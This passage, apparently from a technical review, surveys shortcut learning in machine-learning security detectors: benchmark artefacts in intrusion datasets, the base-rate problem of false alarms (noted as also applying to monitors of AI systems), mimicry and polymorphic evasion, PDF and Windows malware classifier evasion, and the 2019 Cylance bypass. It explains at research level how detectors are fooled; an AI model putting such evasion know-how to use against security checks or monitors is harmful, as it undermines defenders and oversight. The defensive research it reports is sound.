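Mahoney and Chan then tested proper anomaly detectors. LERAD, which learns rules about whole connections, made 87 detections on the simulated traffic and 30 on the mixed traffic, but the share with a plausible explanation rose from 56% to 83%. These percentages are rough, because they judged plausibility by guidelines they called "somewhat subjective" and all the real traffic came from one server. Still, the share rose for all five detectors they tested.

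An anomaly detector sees no labelled attacks in training, so LERAD had not learned to associate any address with attacks. It had learned a very narrow definition of normal traffic, and the test attacks fell outside it for reasons unrelated to their being attacks. The shortcut was in the benchmark, which rewarded any detector that picked up artefacts in the data. The 1999 KDD Cup, a machine learning competition, still used data from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, and researchers published on datasets derived from it for two decades. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) easily found many of the same artefacts with a different tool.

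### The port number

Later data sets replaced the DARPA traffic but still used staged attacks. They often came with precomputed features for each connection, including the destination port, a number that identifies the service the sender wants, such as 80 for unencrypted web pages or 22 for remote login. Researchers usually deleted the addresses, since these obviously identify the attacking machines, but many kept the destination port, reasoning that some attacks target particular services.

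D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, measured how accurately a model could classify traffic from the destination port alone. They took ten data sets, deleted everything except the port and the label, and balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50%. They then trained a small random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and repeated the experiment ten times. NSL-KDD, the cleaned-up version of the KDD Cup data, has no port numbers, so they used its equivalent field for the service. The table gives accuracy for some of the sets.

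| Data set | All attacks together | Best-separated group | Worst-separated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 100% | 55.2% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 99.2% | 71.1% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 100% | 57.9% |

D'hooge and colleagues summarise their results as 70% to 100%, though a few are lower. In the 2018 set, for example, the port hardly separates infiltration attacks from normal traffic, because the five most common ports occur about equally often in both. The port separates attacks from normal traffic best where the attacks are spread over many ports and the simulated users use only a few services.

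The destination port carries no information if a data set balances attacks and normal traffic on every port, and far too much if it doesn't. D'hooge and colleagues therefore want the feature removed from models and future data sets. Mahoney and Chan had been more lenient and accepted it as proper evidence of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which ones respond. This is reasonable, since a scan has to reach ports that ordinary users don't use, but a test bed whose simulated users do little besides browse the web greatly exaggerates how unusual traffic to those ports is.

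D'hooge and colleagues also list about thirty uses of such features in published models. One paper, cited 169 times by March 2022, selected its features automatically, and the procedure ranked the service field or the destination port near the top on two data sets. Nobody retrained the listed models without the port, so the study establishes how much the port could explain but not how much the models relied on it.

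### Reading the rules of a trained model

Finding out what a trained model actually relies on is harder, because nobody can read the rules of a neural network or a large random forest directly. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee that translates such a model into a single decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features. With their suggested settings it works as follows:

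1. Trustee draws a random 30% of the data and labels it with the model's own verdicts, whether or not these are correct.
2. It trains a tree to reproduce the verdicts, finds inputs on which tree and model disagree, and adds corrected copies to the data for the next attempt.
3. After 50 attempts it keeps the tree that agrees best with the model and prunes it to the ten branches that cover the most inputs.
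4. It repeats all of this ten times and returns the tree that agrees most with the others.

A person who knows networks then has to read the tree and decide whether its questions make sense.

One of the models came from a paper on recognising VPN traffic (traffic in an encrypted tunnel), which is the same kind of problem as detecting attacks. The paper reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for a neural network that read the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee's decision tree reproduced all of the network's test verdicts by checking three bytes. The non-VPN recordings all included an Ethernet header, which carries hardware addresses, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The same byte position therefore usually held different fields in the two classes, and the network could tell them apart by how the recordings had been saved.

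When Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes, the network's accuracy did not change, because it could use other shortcuts. Its accuracy fell to roughly chance only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. A tree can therefore match a model on every test input and still describe only one of several rules that are each sufficient to classify those inputs.

Their next case used CIC-IDS2017 and Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. A random forest had caught every Heartbleed attack in the test data, which contained only three before rebalancing. The recorded attacks had all left their connections open between requests, which produced unusually long total waiting times. Jacobs and colleagues made 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server had leaked its data. The forest caught none of them. The top question in Trustee's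 tree was about the size of the server's largest reply, which had barely changed, so the tree alone would not have predicted this failure. The researchers found the timing feature by deleting the reply-size feature and running Trustee again.

Time-to-live was a shortcut again in the CIC-IDS2017 data set. A model called nPrintML, which treats each bit of the packet headers as a feature, scored 0.999 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught. Its tree started with time-to-live bits. All the attacks came from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside it, and the attacking machines ran operating systems with different starting values. Mahoney and Chan had described nearly the same accident fourteen years before the data set appeared. Deleting the time-to-live bits did not help much, as a model retrained on only one field of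 connection options still scored 0.990.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the original nPrintML model on traffic from their own campus, using about 1,350 connections each of normal traffic, port scans and attempts to overload a server. It scored 0.722 on the normal traffic, 0.130 on the scans and zero on the overload attempts, all far below its earlier 0.999. Part of the drop may have other causes, because another detector, Suricata, supplied the labels, and the campus attacks may not have resembled the staged ones.

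The anomaly detector Kitsune is a less clear-cut case. Arp and colleagues had found that a simple statistical baseline did about as well. In a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, Kitsune responded mainly to the number of packets per second. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the scanning packets, its scores fell into the range of normal traffic. An attack that floods its target needs high traffic volume, but a scan for new victims can go slowly. Jacobs and colleagues stress that Kitsune may do well on other attacks, and that the few published models they could reproduce do not represent the field.

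### Newer data, similar marks

*Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still calls CIC-IDS2017 "a top standard", although the list of its known faults has grown. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, reports labelling errors in the dataset and its 2018 successor, along with an unrealistic separation in time between attacks and normal traffic. *ST-GAT* (2026) adds that the program that computes the connection features introduced artefacts into the 2018 data. According to *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Lanvin and colleagues showed in 2023 that correcting the labels in the 2017 dataset changes how well detectors appear to perform.

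Newer test beds leave similar traces in their data. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a benchmark of 3.6 million connections among internet-connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, and the benchmark's makers recorded each category in its own time window. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of features and tested them on recording sessions not used in training. Each score is the average of the F1 measure for attacks and the F1 measure for normal traffic.

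| Features | LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except timestamps | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| The same without addresses | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| Traffic behaviour only (sizes, timing, volumes) | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| Behaviour plus timestamps | 99.3% | 90.6% |

A decision tree can split time into intervals and learn which ones contained attacks. A linear model gives time a single weight, so it can only learn that later traffic is more or less suspicious, which did not help here.

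Removing the addresses barely changed the scores, even though the addresses identified the attacker nearly perfectly. Scores improved only when Roy and Minu also removed the ports and protocol details. An obvious shortcut in the data is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on it, because other features may carry the same information. The improvement is uncertain, since scores varied by six to eight points between the three random splits.

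Removing features also led to missed attacks. With ports and protocol details, LightGBM caught 27.8% of the connections in which infected devices covertly contact their controller through the internet's name-lookup system. Using behaviour alone, none of the four models caught any. The experiment cannot show whether the lost detections relied on real evidence or on artefacts of the test bed.

Dividing connections at random between training and test data puts parts of the same recording session in both. In Roy and Minu's tests, this raised the share of attacks caught by up to 14%. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) removed suspect features in three progressively larger groups, beginning with time-to-live, and tested each version on the original data set and on a different one. Scores on the original data hardly changed. Performance on the other data set recovered only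 after the largest removal, and the model still missed 12.9% of attacks.

Some groups have cleaned up their inputs. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) deleted identifiers and features derived from the labels, then checked that no single remaining feature separated attacks from normal traffic too well. That check would have caught the destination port but would miss shortcuts spread over many weak features, which the removal experiment suggests are common.

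### Rare attacks and false alarms

Better data would not have solved every problem. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why working intrusion detection systems so seldom used machine learning, despite its success in product recommendation and spam filtering. Part of their answer is that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are constant and mostly harmless. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in other applications. A spam filter can lean towards letting mail through because missed spam only annoys someone, but a missed intrusion can be a disaster, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

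They also pointed to a "semantic gap". A detector reports that a connection is unusual, but the operator needs to know what that means and whether to act. Finally, they noted that a lack of good data made sound evaluation difficult. They advised researchers to work out what a detector is responding to before treating a high score as success. Trustee was later designed to make that easier.

The cost of false alarms follows from simple arithmetic, which Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out in 2000. Let *a* be the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

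P(attack | alarm) = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, which logs 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks, so *a* is 0.00002. A detector that catches every attack and flags only one harmless event in a thousand would raise two true alarms and 100 false ones a day, so about 2% of its alarms would be real. The next table gives results for other rates at the same site.

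| Harmless events flagged | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real, if it catches all attacks | Alarms that are real, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms makes an alarm much more likely to be real, while catching more attacks barely helps. Axelsson thought that operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships because he had no experiments from computer security. His event counts are also assumptions, but the result holds even when they change greatly, and it applies equally to monitors that watch AI systems for rare misbehaviour.

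Test data hide this problem. The DARPA evaluation had about 20 attacks a day, so if a system caught half of them and raised ten false alarms a day, half of its alarms would have been correct. At Axelsson's site, the same system would raise one true alarm and ten false ones a day. D'hooge and colleagues' port-only model for CIC-IDS2017 was 91.8% accurate, but it wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless connections left over after the dataset was balanced. At that rate, 100,000 harmless connections a day would produce about 15,000 false alarms.

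### Attacks made to look normal

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), by David Wagner and Paolo Soto, showed that an attacker can make an intrusion resemble ordinary activity. The detector they attacked monitored a single computer instead of a network, and had learned which short sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system. An attacker could reach the same goal through a sequence that the detector accepted, partly by inserting requests that had no effect, much as spammers add innocent words to get a message past a filter.

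Prahlad Fogla and colleagues did something similar for network traffic in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). They studied detectors that learn how often each byte value occurs in normal payloads, and showed that an attacker who has observed some of a network's normal traffic can encode and pad an attack until its byte frequencies match. In both studies, the detectors measured something that accompanies normal behaviour in real use, not just by accident in a test bed, but an attack can imitate it and still work.

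Intruders imitate normal traffic. ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intrusion methods, lists malware that communicates with its controllers over ordinary web protocols to blend in. In the SolarWinds intrusion, which the security company FireEye disclosed in December 2020, the malware disguised its messages as the usage reports that the compromised product normally sent. Such disguises also work against firewalls, fixed rules and human analysts, so their use does not show that anyone had studied a learned detector and found its weak point.

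The artefacts in the data sets have mostly spoiled research results, and there is little evidence that attackers exploited them in the field. None of the studies above documents an intruder who adjusted time-to-live or chose a port to get past a learned detector. Intruders would seldom have needed to, because a model that has learned the layout of a test bed is likely to fail on a real network anyway, as nPrintML did on the campus traffic. Sommer and Paxson considered elaborate evasion a small risk for most sites, since most attackers at the time took whatever vulnerable machine they found. The public record could be missing cases, though, because companies rarely publish which features their detectors use, and a missed intrusion leaves no alarm to examine.

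## Malicious documents and programs: what file classifiers relied on

An attacker can alter a malicious file in private as often as necessary and send out only the version that works. The attacker can also change much of a typical file without affecting what it does. A classifier that analyzes files without running them takes those parts as input too, and several published classifiers relied heavily on them.

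### Judging a file without running it

Antivirus products examine most files without running them, a method known as static analysis. It is safe because the malicious code never starts, and it is fast, which matters because there are so many files to check. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* reports that VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines, analysed more than 680,000 new files a day.

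*Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the raw file, the attributes that a program extracts from it, and the numerical features that the learning algorithm receives. The attributes can be metadata, such as the file's size, author and creation date, or they can describe its structure, meaning its parts and how they refer to each other. Some neural networks skip the extraction and read the raw bytes.

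All three kinds of input contain parts that don't affect the file's behaviour. The body of a PDF document consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. A malicious script does the same damage whatever the author field contains and however many harmless images surround it. A Windows program begins with several headers. Windows needs some of them to load the program, but one is there mainly for compatibility with DOS, the system that preceded Windows. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into programs, also leave unused gaps between a program's sections.

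A careless change can break a malicious file, so researchers who test evasion check that the altered file is still malicious. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does.

### PDFrate and its public score

*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) presented PDFrate, a classifier that became a standard target for such tests. Its developer had started work in 2009, when attackers were exploiting a series of previously unknown PDF flaws, and released it as a public website in 2012 (*Announcing PDFrate Public Service*). PDFrate used 202 hand-defined features, including file size, author name, creation date, and the number and position of certain keywords. A later copy, built on the 135 features that PDFrate's makers had publicly documented, reached about 99% accuracy in ordinary tests.

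Some of these features helped predict whether a file was malicious for reasons unrelated to the attack. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that strong predictors often result from the attacker's "laziness", and give as an example whether a PDF names an author. An attacker can easily fill in a name, and the attack still works.

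The website gave everyone verdict access, since anyone could submit a file and read its estimated probability of being malicious. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov studied what an attacker could do with this access in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). PDFrate's makers had documented it well enough that outsiders could reconstruct part of the feature list, repeat the training procedure and obtain some of the training data. Šrndić and Laskov simulated attackers with different amounts of this knowledge. In one scenario, the attacker made a malicious file resemble a particular benign one as closely as possible.

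Šrndić and Laskov report that even simple attacks substantially reduced PDFrate's scores and accuracy. The defence that PDFrate's makers had proposed worked only if the attack was exactly the one they had anticipated. The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed around one kind of spammer had the same weakness. In a doctoral thesis, Šrndić concluded that an attacker who controls only part of a classifier's features can make malware look benign.

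### Five hundred files and an automated search

Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF classifier that later papers call SL2013. It ignores metadata and uses structural paths, the chains of references that lead from a document's root to each object. For each document, it records which of 6,087 common paths are present. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013) describes this as classifying documents by "side-effects from malicious content within their structure". A side effect can be a shortcut feature, because an attacker may be able to remove it and keep the content that caused it. A later version called Hidost merged paths with similar meanings, which left 961 features.

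Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, tested PDFrate and the structural classifier without using knowledge of their features. Their program altered malicious PDFs at random, guided by the classifier's score and by a sandbox that showed whether each variant was still malicious. They report that it found evasive variants for all 500 malicious files in the test. An earlier poster by Xu and colleagues attributes such weaknesses to non-robust features.

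The figure of 500 out of 500 is slightly too high for the structural classifier, SL2013. When Tong and colleagues repeated the attack, they found an error that had caused the program to evaluate SL2013 on the wrong features. After correcting it, they ran the search on 100 of the files, and SL2013 caught 16. Hidost, its newer version, and a copy of PDFrate each caught only two. These rates may not hold for malicious PDFs in general, because Xu and colleagues had picked the files from 10,980 malicious PDFs for behaviour that the sandbox recognised reliably.

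### Finding the features an attack needs

Tong and colleagues then used the sandbox for defence. They identified conserved features, the ones an attack cannot do without, by experiment:

1. They removed each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran what was left in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the attack did not need that object.
2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a benign document and ran the file again. If it was still malicious, they dropped that object from the list too.
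3. They combined the results from many files, and discarded a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one.

Eight of SL2013's 6,087 features survived. Four involve JavaScript, the language of most scripts in PDFs. The others include the list of pages, which benign documents also have, and the entry for what happens when someone opens the document.

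Statistics alone would not have found the eight conserved features. When Tong and colleagues limited a linear classifier to eight features, only three of the features it used were conserved. The classifier had to use 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

The conserved features are too few to make a good detector by themselves. A classifier that used only these eight withstood the automated search every time. But when the researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to make a simulated attacker more realistic. That attacker starts from a malicious file with features m and looks for altered features x that

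minimise f(x) + λ · Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)², with xᵢ = mᵢ for every conserved feature i

Here f is the classifier's score and λ sets the penalty for each change. The researchers added the resulting examples to the training data, labelled them malicious, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until the simulated attacker found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds. Without the condition on conserved features, the simulated attacker could "evade" the classifier by deleting the script that does the damage, and the classifier would learn from attacks that could not work.

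The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files that the classifier still caught after the automated search had tried to disguise them.

| Classifier | Original | Trained against simulated attacker, any feature can change | Trained against simulated attacker, conserved features fixed | Trained on the search's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
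| PDFrate copy, with counts and sizes | 2 | 100 | not tested | 96 |
| PDFrate copy, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

The result in the last row surprised the researchers. They had only replaced each measurement with a record of whether it was zero, yet the search never succeeded. One plausible reason is that adding more of something already in the file changes its count but not whether that count is zero.

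Training on the search's output gave the best result for SL2013, but this protection did not extend to other attacks. One such attack added features typical of benign files to malicious ones. Most of the classifiers that had resisted the search detected none of the resulting samples, while those trained with conserved features detected all of them. The attack produced only lists of features, not working PDFs, though adding objects to a PDF is usually possible.

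A classifier can miss a feature that is essential to the attack, because it depends on its own software to detect that feature. In one test, the malicious scripts were in parts of the document that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. Another test exploited a flaw in how the PDFrate copy extracted features, which made it miss scripts that were present. In that test, a classifier that used only conserved features caught nothing, while one that used all the features and had been trained with the conserved ones fixed still caught 98%.

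These PDF classifiers date from 2012 to 2016, and the test files came from a public archive released in 2013, so the percentages are of little use for judging any current product. The method for finding conserved features is less dated, because it requires only a sandbox and a way to tell whether the attack still works.

### Headers and padding in Windows programs

Engineers chose PDFrate's features by hand. MalConv, a neural network that Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, reads up to two megabytes of a Windows program and computes its own features. In principle, it could have learned to recognise malicious code directly.

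Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, investigated which bytes affected its verdicts. They used a method called integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank input x′ to the actual file x and adds up how strongly the score f responds to each feature along the way:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

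The contributions of all features add up to the difference between the file's score and the score of an empty file, which the researchers used as the blank input.

The headers that tell Windows how to load a program contributed more to MalConv's decisions than any other part of the file. The old DOS header also had some influence, although Windows ignores nearly all of it. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv had learned nothing meaningful from the program's code or data. Their measurements don't fully support this, because the code section also had a large effect. Malicious programs may also differ from benign ones in how their headers tell Windows to load them, so the loading headers could be relevant evidence.

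The researchers then altered only those bytes of the DOS header that Windows ignores, and 52 of 60 malicious programs passed as benign. MalConv's score therefore depended on bytes that have no effect on how a program runs. But the researchers chose the new values with full access to the network, so they may have exploited a weakness in its particular weights. The experiment does not establish that these bytes predicted malice in the training data, as a shortcut feature would. The researchers also point out that a defender could easily restore the standard header, which would stop this attack but leave MalConv just as dependent on the other headers.

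In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to MalConv and a deeper network they call BBDNN, using 210 malicious and 210 benign programs. They measured how much of the total relevance fell on the DOS header, the code, and the padding that compilers leave between sections.

| Network and type of file | DOS header | Compiler padding | Code |
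|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% |
| MalConv, malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| BBDNN, benign | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% |

Code has the largest share in every row, which makes MalConv look better than it did in 2019. But the new study did not measure the loading headers separately. Subtracting the shares it did measure leaves roughly 30% of the relevance in malicious programs for the headers and everything else in the file. The two studies also add up contributions differently, so the later one does not refute the earlier.

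The high figures for padding in benign programs are surprising because padding does nothing. They may partly reflect the choice of benign files, which all came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. Programs from one company could easily share layout conventions that other benign software lacks. Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and they did not test whether changing the padding changed the verdicts. Although the measurements are from 2025, both networks are older designs, MalConv from 2017 and BBDNN from 2019, so the figures do not describe the newest classifiers.

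### Packing taken as a sign of malice

Packing hides most of a program's original code from a static classifier, but the packing itself is easy to detect. In data from a security company, Aghakhani and colleagues found that about 75% of malicious programs were packed, but so were up to 50% of benign ones.

To demonstrate the shortcut, they packed benign training programs with four packers and malicious ones with five others, then tested the classifier on programs with the packers swapped. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, depending on which packers they assigned to each class. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the classifier was relying almost entirely on the packer, not the program inside. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the Android experiment provided, because nobody in that experiment changed the suspected clue.

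Including packed benign programs in the training data reduced false positives. With none in training, the classifier flagged 99.76% of the packed benign programs that the researchers had prepared. When all the benign training programs were packed, it flagged 16.03%. Packers leave some traces of the original file, such as parts of its embedded resources, which the classifier could use.

Those traces are not necessarily signs of malicious behaviour, and they vary between packers. When the researchers left one packer out of the training data and tested on it, the classifier flagged between 5% and 83% of benign programs, depending on the packer. They also wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program. The classifier should then have done no better than guessing, but it reached 72.67% accuracy, largely because the benign programs in the collection tended to be bigger. After the researchers removed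 file size and a related measure of randomness and repeated the feature selection on what remained, accuracy fell to 50%.

Commercial products had similar trouble. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues sent packed programs to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six engines whose makers described them as static and based on machine learning. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs. Depending on the engine and packer, the engines flagged 67% to 92% of the benign programs and missed 9% to 34% of the malicious ones. The error rates were similar for the researchers' own packer, which the engines had presumably never seen, so the bad reputation of particular packers does not explain the errors. An engine on VirusTotal can behave differently from the product a customer installs, and these figures are more than seven years old.

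These errors can spread to other classifiers because many researchers label their training files by how many VirusTotal engines flag each one as malicious. If the engines flag packed benign programs, those programs enter new training sets as malware, and the next classifier learns the same shortcut from the mislabeled data.

Training on a balanced mix of packers did not stop deliberate evasion either. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier this way and took 2,494 malicious programs that it had detected. After they added content typical of benign files to these programs, 2,483 evaded detection. Other researchers used a similar method against the commercial product Cylance in the same year.

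### Recordings from sandboxes and from real machines

Many of these shortcuts exist because a static classifier analyses a program without running it. A behavioural detector runs the program and classifies a recording of its actions, such as the files it opens and the processes it starts, so packing and padding should matter much less. But researchers usually make the detector's training recordings in a sandbox.

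Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested whether behavioral malware detectors work on ordinary computers. They used about a million recordings of program behavior, made between January and July 2018 on the computers of an antivirus company's customers in more than 100 countries. For comparison, they collected recordings of programs from the same period in two commercial sandboxes. They tested three published designs, the newest from 2023, with thresholds set so that each detector flagged 1% of benign programs.

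| Training recordings | Test recordings | Malicious programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | about 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |

The 17% figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best versions of the detector by their results on the real machines. When they picked by results in the training sandbox, as a developer without customer data would have to, the best design caught 11% on the real machines. It caught 61% in the other sandbox, a third less than in the training sandbox.

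Part of the drop comes from the mix of malware rather than from shortcuts. Antivirus products first try methods that need less computation, so a behavioural detector on a customer's computer judges only the programs those methods could not settle. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the real machines, the best design's detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, even though the environment had not changed.

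Much of the remaining gap comes from features that exist only in the sandbox. In one sandbox, a file name from the Sogou web browser appeared in the recordings of 9% of the training programs, all of them malicious. On real machines, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. In the other sandbox, the same was true of a name linked to the music service Spotify. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such features and attribute them to the software that happened to be installed on each sandbox.

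Detectors also learned to treat short recordings of a program's behavior as suspicious. Many malicious programs check whether they are in a sandbox and, if so, stop early to hide what they do, which makes their recordings short. This shortcut raises detectors' scores in sandbox tests but does not help on real machines, where malware has no reason to stop early and short recordings are no more likely to be malicious than long ones. Attackers who wrote these checks to fool sandboxes thus also misled detectors trained on sandbox recordings, without having to know anything about the detectors.

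Training on real machines removes the sandbox's peculiarities, but the detectors still missed about half of the malware. The same program can behave very differently on different computers, and some benign programs look suspicious because of legitimate behavior. For example, updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, scored about two and a half times the average for benign recordings, probably because they make sensitive changes to the computer.

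The low rates are for the behavioural detector alone, so they do not mean that antivirus products miss most malware. If the earlier stages caught 95% of malicious programs and the behavioural detector caught 17% of the rest, the product would catch just under 96% overall. If the behavioural detector caught 49% of the rest, the total would be about 97.5%. The recordings are old, come from one company's customers and include only about 900 malicious programs, all of which had got past that company's defences at the time.

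Kaya and colleagues tried to make the detectors less dependent on where a program was recorded. They adjusted the training data and trained the detectors to treat two recordings of the same program alike, even if they came from different sandboxes. This raised the detection rate on real machines from 17% to 22% for detectors trained on sandbox recordings. Similar measures raised it from 49% to 52% for detectors trained on recordings from real machines.

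## Two commercial products bypassed in 2019: Cylance and Proofpoint

Most of the file classifiers described so far were research models or copies that researchers rebuilt from published descriptions. In 2019, two small teams found similar weaknesses in commercial security products. One team reverse-engineered the antivirus program CylancePROTECT and found that adding text from a video game to malware made the program classify most of it as harmless. The other team had no access to the internals of Proofpoint's mail filter, but built an imitation of it using the scores that the filter wrote into messages.

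### An antivirus built around one model

CylancePROTECT runs on the customer's computers and uses a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance said that, unlike traditional antivirus software, its engine did not need an update for every new piece of malware and could detect malicious files two years before anyone wrote them. This claim had some support from a test that Cylance commissioned, in which a 2015 version detected malware that did not appear until 2016 and 2018. BlackBerry bought Cylance for $1.4 billion in 2019.

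Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the engine examined 4 million features, and that the company had trained it on about a billion files and retrained it roughly every six months. The copy that the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber analysed in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) used only 7,000 features. The firm supposed that Cylance had started with many more and kept the most useful ones.

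The network computed a file's score in three stages. The first turned the 7,000 features x into 256 new ones, the second turned those into another 256, and the third produced a single number:

score = φ(C · φ(B · φ(A · x)))

A, B and C are tables of trained weights. After each stage, a function φ maps the results to a fixed range. Without it, the three stages would reduce to one weighted sum. The product logged the score on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign, so a high score means a harmless file, the reverse of the convention in the earlier examples.

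Many of the 7,000 features depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text. Programs contain text such as error messages and the names of other files, and they can also contain text that they never use.

### How much malware got through

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019. Its researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, had noticed that Cylance made exceptions for certain families of legitimate software, including a popular online game. They added text from the game to known malware without changing the malicious code. Vice reports that Cylance's score rose from −799 to 998 for Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and from −1,000 to 545 for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017.

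The published success rates differ:

| Source of the figure | Malware tested | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Top ten malware of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber, as reported by Vice | 384 files from online collections | about 84% |
| Skylight Cyber, after adding the text more than once | The same 384 files | 88.5% |
| CERT Coordination Center, citing the published reports | not stated | about 85% |
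| Cylance's internal tests | not stated | 50% |

The first four figures are compatible. The "close to 90%" in Skylight Cyber's summary is the 88.5% it reached by repeating the text. If every file had an 84% chance of passing, all of the top ten would pass about one time in six, so the perfect result on ten files adds little to the result on 384.

At Cylance's 50% rate, ten successes out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. Cylance must have used different malware, different settings or a different definition of success, but its public statements do not explain which. The 50% figure comes from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects and coordinates reports of software flaws. The group did not try to settle the disagreement, because an attacker would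 need little effort at either rate. That seems right, since someone who owns a copy of the product can check each altered file before sending it and needs only one that passes.

Skylight Cyber called the bypass "universal" because the same text worked on unrelated kinds of malware without any tailoring. Cylance objected to the term. In its statement of 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but described it as a technique for getting past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". "Universal" does overstate the result, since at least one file in ten still set off an alarm. However, the bypassed component was the product's main one. Permeh told Vice that the product also used traditional signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence. When the researchers ran altered malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, nothing else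 in the product stopped it.

### How an exception for games became a weakness

Ashkenazy told Vice that Cylance had been getting false positives on games. None of the accounts explains why. Copy protection is a plausible cause, because software publishers use some of the same packing methods as malware authors.

Part of Cylance's answer was a list of exceptions, which the product consulted after the network had scored a file. The list had a few dozen entries, each describing a family of programs by its typical feature values c. The product adjusted the file's own features to a common scale, giving values z, and computed the distance between the two:

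d = √Σ (zᵢ − cᵢ)²

If the distance was small enough, the list overrode the network's verdict. Skylight Cyber considered disguising malware as one of the listed programs but soon dropped the idea, because the distance depended on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. A file had to resemble the listed program in nearly every respect.

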